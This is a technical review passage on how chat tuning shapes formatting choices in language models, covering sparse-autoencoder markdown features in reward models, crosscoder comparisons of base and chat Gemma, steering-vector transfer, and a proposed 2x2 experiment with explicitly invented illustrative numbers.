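In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a reward model that responds to markdown. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express a model's internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They prepared 500 answers in two versions, one with markdown and one without, and ranked the features by how strongly and consistently the markdown version activated them.

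Most of the top 100 features were in layers 1 to 3. Switching off the ten best made six Llama-based reward models 7.3 points more accurate on average on the hardest part of a benchmark for style bias. So the features help cause the preference for formatting.

The dictionaries came from the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the reward models seem to have largely inherited their markdown detectors from its training and acquired the preference for markdown later. The search covered only layers 0 to 9, because the dictionaries described the reward models' later layers poorly. Those layers could contain other markdown features.

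These features also detect formatting that is already written, which is easier than predicting it. A reward model processes a finished answer, so an early layer can detect the hash signs and bullets almost directly. At the end of the prompt, a chat model has not started its answer, so there are no such marks from it to detect. The features' concentration in layers 1 to 3 is therefore no reason to expect a coming list to be readable there, especially as probes for other properties of an answer did poorly in early layers.

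### Features added by chat tuning

To find out what tuning changes inside the chat model itself, researchers can build one dictionary for the base and chat versions together. A crosscoder does this. For a given token, both models share the strengths f of the features, but each model has its own vector d for each feature. Leaving out constant terms, the crosscoder approximates the two models' vectors as:

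h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(base)

h_chat ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(chat)

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the standard way of training crosscoders makes many features look specific to the chat model when they are not. A feature looks chat-specific if its vector is long in the chat model and close to zero in the base model. The standard method penalises long vectors, so it can shrink a feature's base vector to zero even though the base model uses that feature. Limiting the number of active features instead of penalising long vectors largely avoided this.

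They used the better method to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at the middle layer. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, such as the markers that open and close a turn. Others responded to requests the model should refuse, to false statements by the user, or to the length of answer the user asked for. Among the examples they describe, the features for requested length are the closest to layout.

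They also tested how much the template tokens matter. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, replaced only those at template tokens with the chat model's, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Without the replacement, the next-token predictions differed from those of an ordinary chat run, and this difference was more than three times as large at the start of a response as over the whole response. The replacement removed about half of the difference over the first few tokens.

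In Gemma, the last prompt token is a template token, so these results are a good reason to look for a format choice there, but they don't show that the choice is there. The replacement covered all template tokens, including those earlier in the prompt, and its effect was measured on next-token predictions throughout a response that the chat model had already written. Much of the effect could come from a difference in how the response opens, which may not determine whether a list follows.

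Crosscoders also can't show whether tuning creates a choice or strengthens one. Minder and colleagues point out that the method doesn't distinguish a new feature from an old one that tuning has made active in new places. If a base model has a feature for instructions in manuals, and tuning makes it active at the end of every "how do I" request, it might look new in the crosscoder.

### Moving the tuned behaviour into a base model

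Another approach is to add vectors from the tuned model to the base model without changing its weights. Stolfo and colleagues built their vectors for instructions such as JSON and bullet lists from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, then added them to the base versions. The vectors worked, and sometimes did better than vectors from the base model itself.

The base model must therefore already be able to turn such a vector into the right kind of output, which is evidence that tuning doesn't build all the machinery for formats. The transfer is weaker evidence about whether the base model chooses a format before it writes, because steering at every token can work just by making bullet symbols more likely. Two versions of a model would respond to such steering in the same way if both mapped internal vectors to output tokens in roughly the same way.

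The tuned model's vectors sometimes worked better than the base model's. Both sets came from the end of the prompt, where the tuned model may gather the format instruction more cleanly because it has learned to act on instructions there. The base model may have the same information spread over the words of the instruction. Other differences between the models could also produce a stronger vector.

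*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a LessWrong post, describes vectors trained to make the base model Qwen3-4B behave like an assistant without changing its weights. The simplest version added one vector at each of the 36 layers, about 92,000 numbers in all. Training adjusted these numbers to make a set of example conversations more probable. In a test on 25 tasks, graded by another language model, the steered model approached the official tuned version in following instructions and being helpful. Its main weakness was that it often failed to end its turn.

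The vectors were the same for every question, so they couldn't specify a table for one request and a paragraph for another. If the steered model's layouts varied sensibly with the question, the base model's own weights would have to choose the layout, and the vectors would only make it act as an assistant. This would support the view that tuning activates and regularises an existing ability. But the author did not measure layout, the test was small, and its scores did not entirely match the author's own impression of the models. Labelling the layouts of the steered answers would extend the experiment with little effort.

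### A fair comparison

To separate the effect of tuning from that of the prompt, researchers have to give the base and tuned models the same text. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) made this comparison for a different habit, adding disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". Maczan asked eight pairs of base and tuned models questions about themselves. Disclaimers appeared in 12% of the base models' answers to plain text, 36% of the tuned models' answers to the same text, and 53% of the tuned models' answers in the chat template.

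Tuning thus accounted for 24 points of the difference and the template for another 17. The pattern was similar in the average internal states at the middle layer, where the tuned models without the template were on average 38% of the way from the base models to the tuned models with the template. If layout behaves similarly, comparing a base model on plain text with a tuned model in its template will exaggerate the effect of tuning.

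Maczan did not run the base models with the template, so the experiment can't show whether the template has an effect only after tuning. A test of layout should use all four combinations:

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | "Question: How do I descale a kettle? Answer:" | The same question in the tuned model's template |
| Tuned model | The same plain text | The same template |

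Neither version should include worked examples, because they would suggest a layout. If a base model won't answer without them, both models should get the same examples, with lists and prose equally common. A template can also put the base model at a disadvantage because the template's markers may have been rare or absent in the original training, which is one reason to include plain text for both models. Base models sometimes write another question instead of an answer, and the researcher should count these cases separately rather than label them as prose.

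For each combination, the researcher would measure what fraction of the possible improvement over a text baseline the probes achieve, as in the earlier single-model test.

The most informative step is to predict both models' layouts from the base model's states. Suppose the base model has a text baseline of 0.50 and a ceiling of 0.60, while the tuned model has a baseline of 0.84 and a ceiling of 0.93. The table uses invented numbers to show how much of the gap between baseline and ceiling probes would recover under each account.

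| What tuning does | Base states, base layouts | Base states, tuned layouts | Tuned states, tuned layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a format choice | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Strengthens a weak choice | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Only makes answers more regular | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the bottom row, the probe's accuracy would still rise from 0.56 on the base model's layouts to 0.89 on the tuned model's. That rise alone would not be strong evidence that tuning had created a choice, because the base model's states on the same text (middle column) would predict the tuned model's layouts just as well as the tuned model's own states.

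The states also need a causal test. The researcher could run the base model with and without the tuned model's state at the last prompt token, copied in layer by layer, and force the same opening words in both runs. If lists became more common only with the copy, the tuned state would carry something the base model can use to produce them. Repeating the test after each stage of training, first on example answers and then on preferences, would show when that effect appears.
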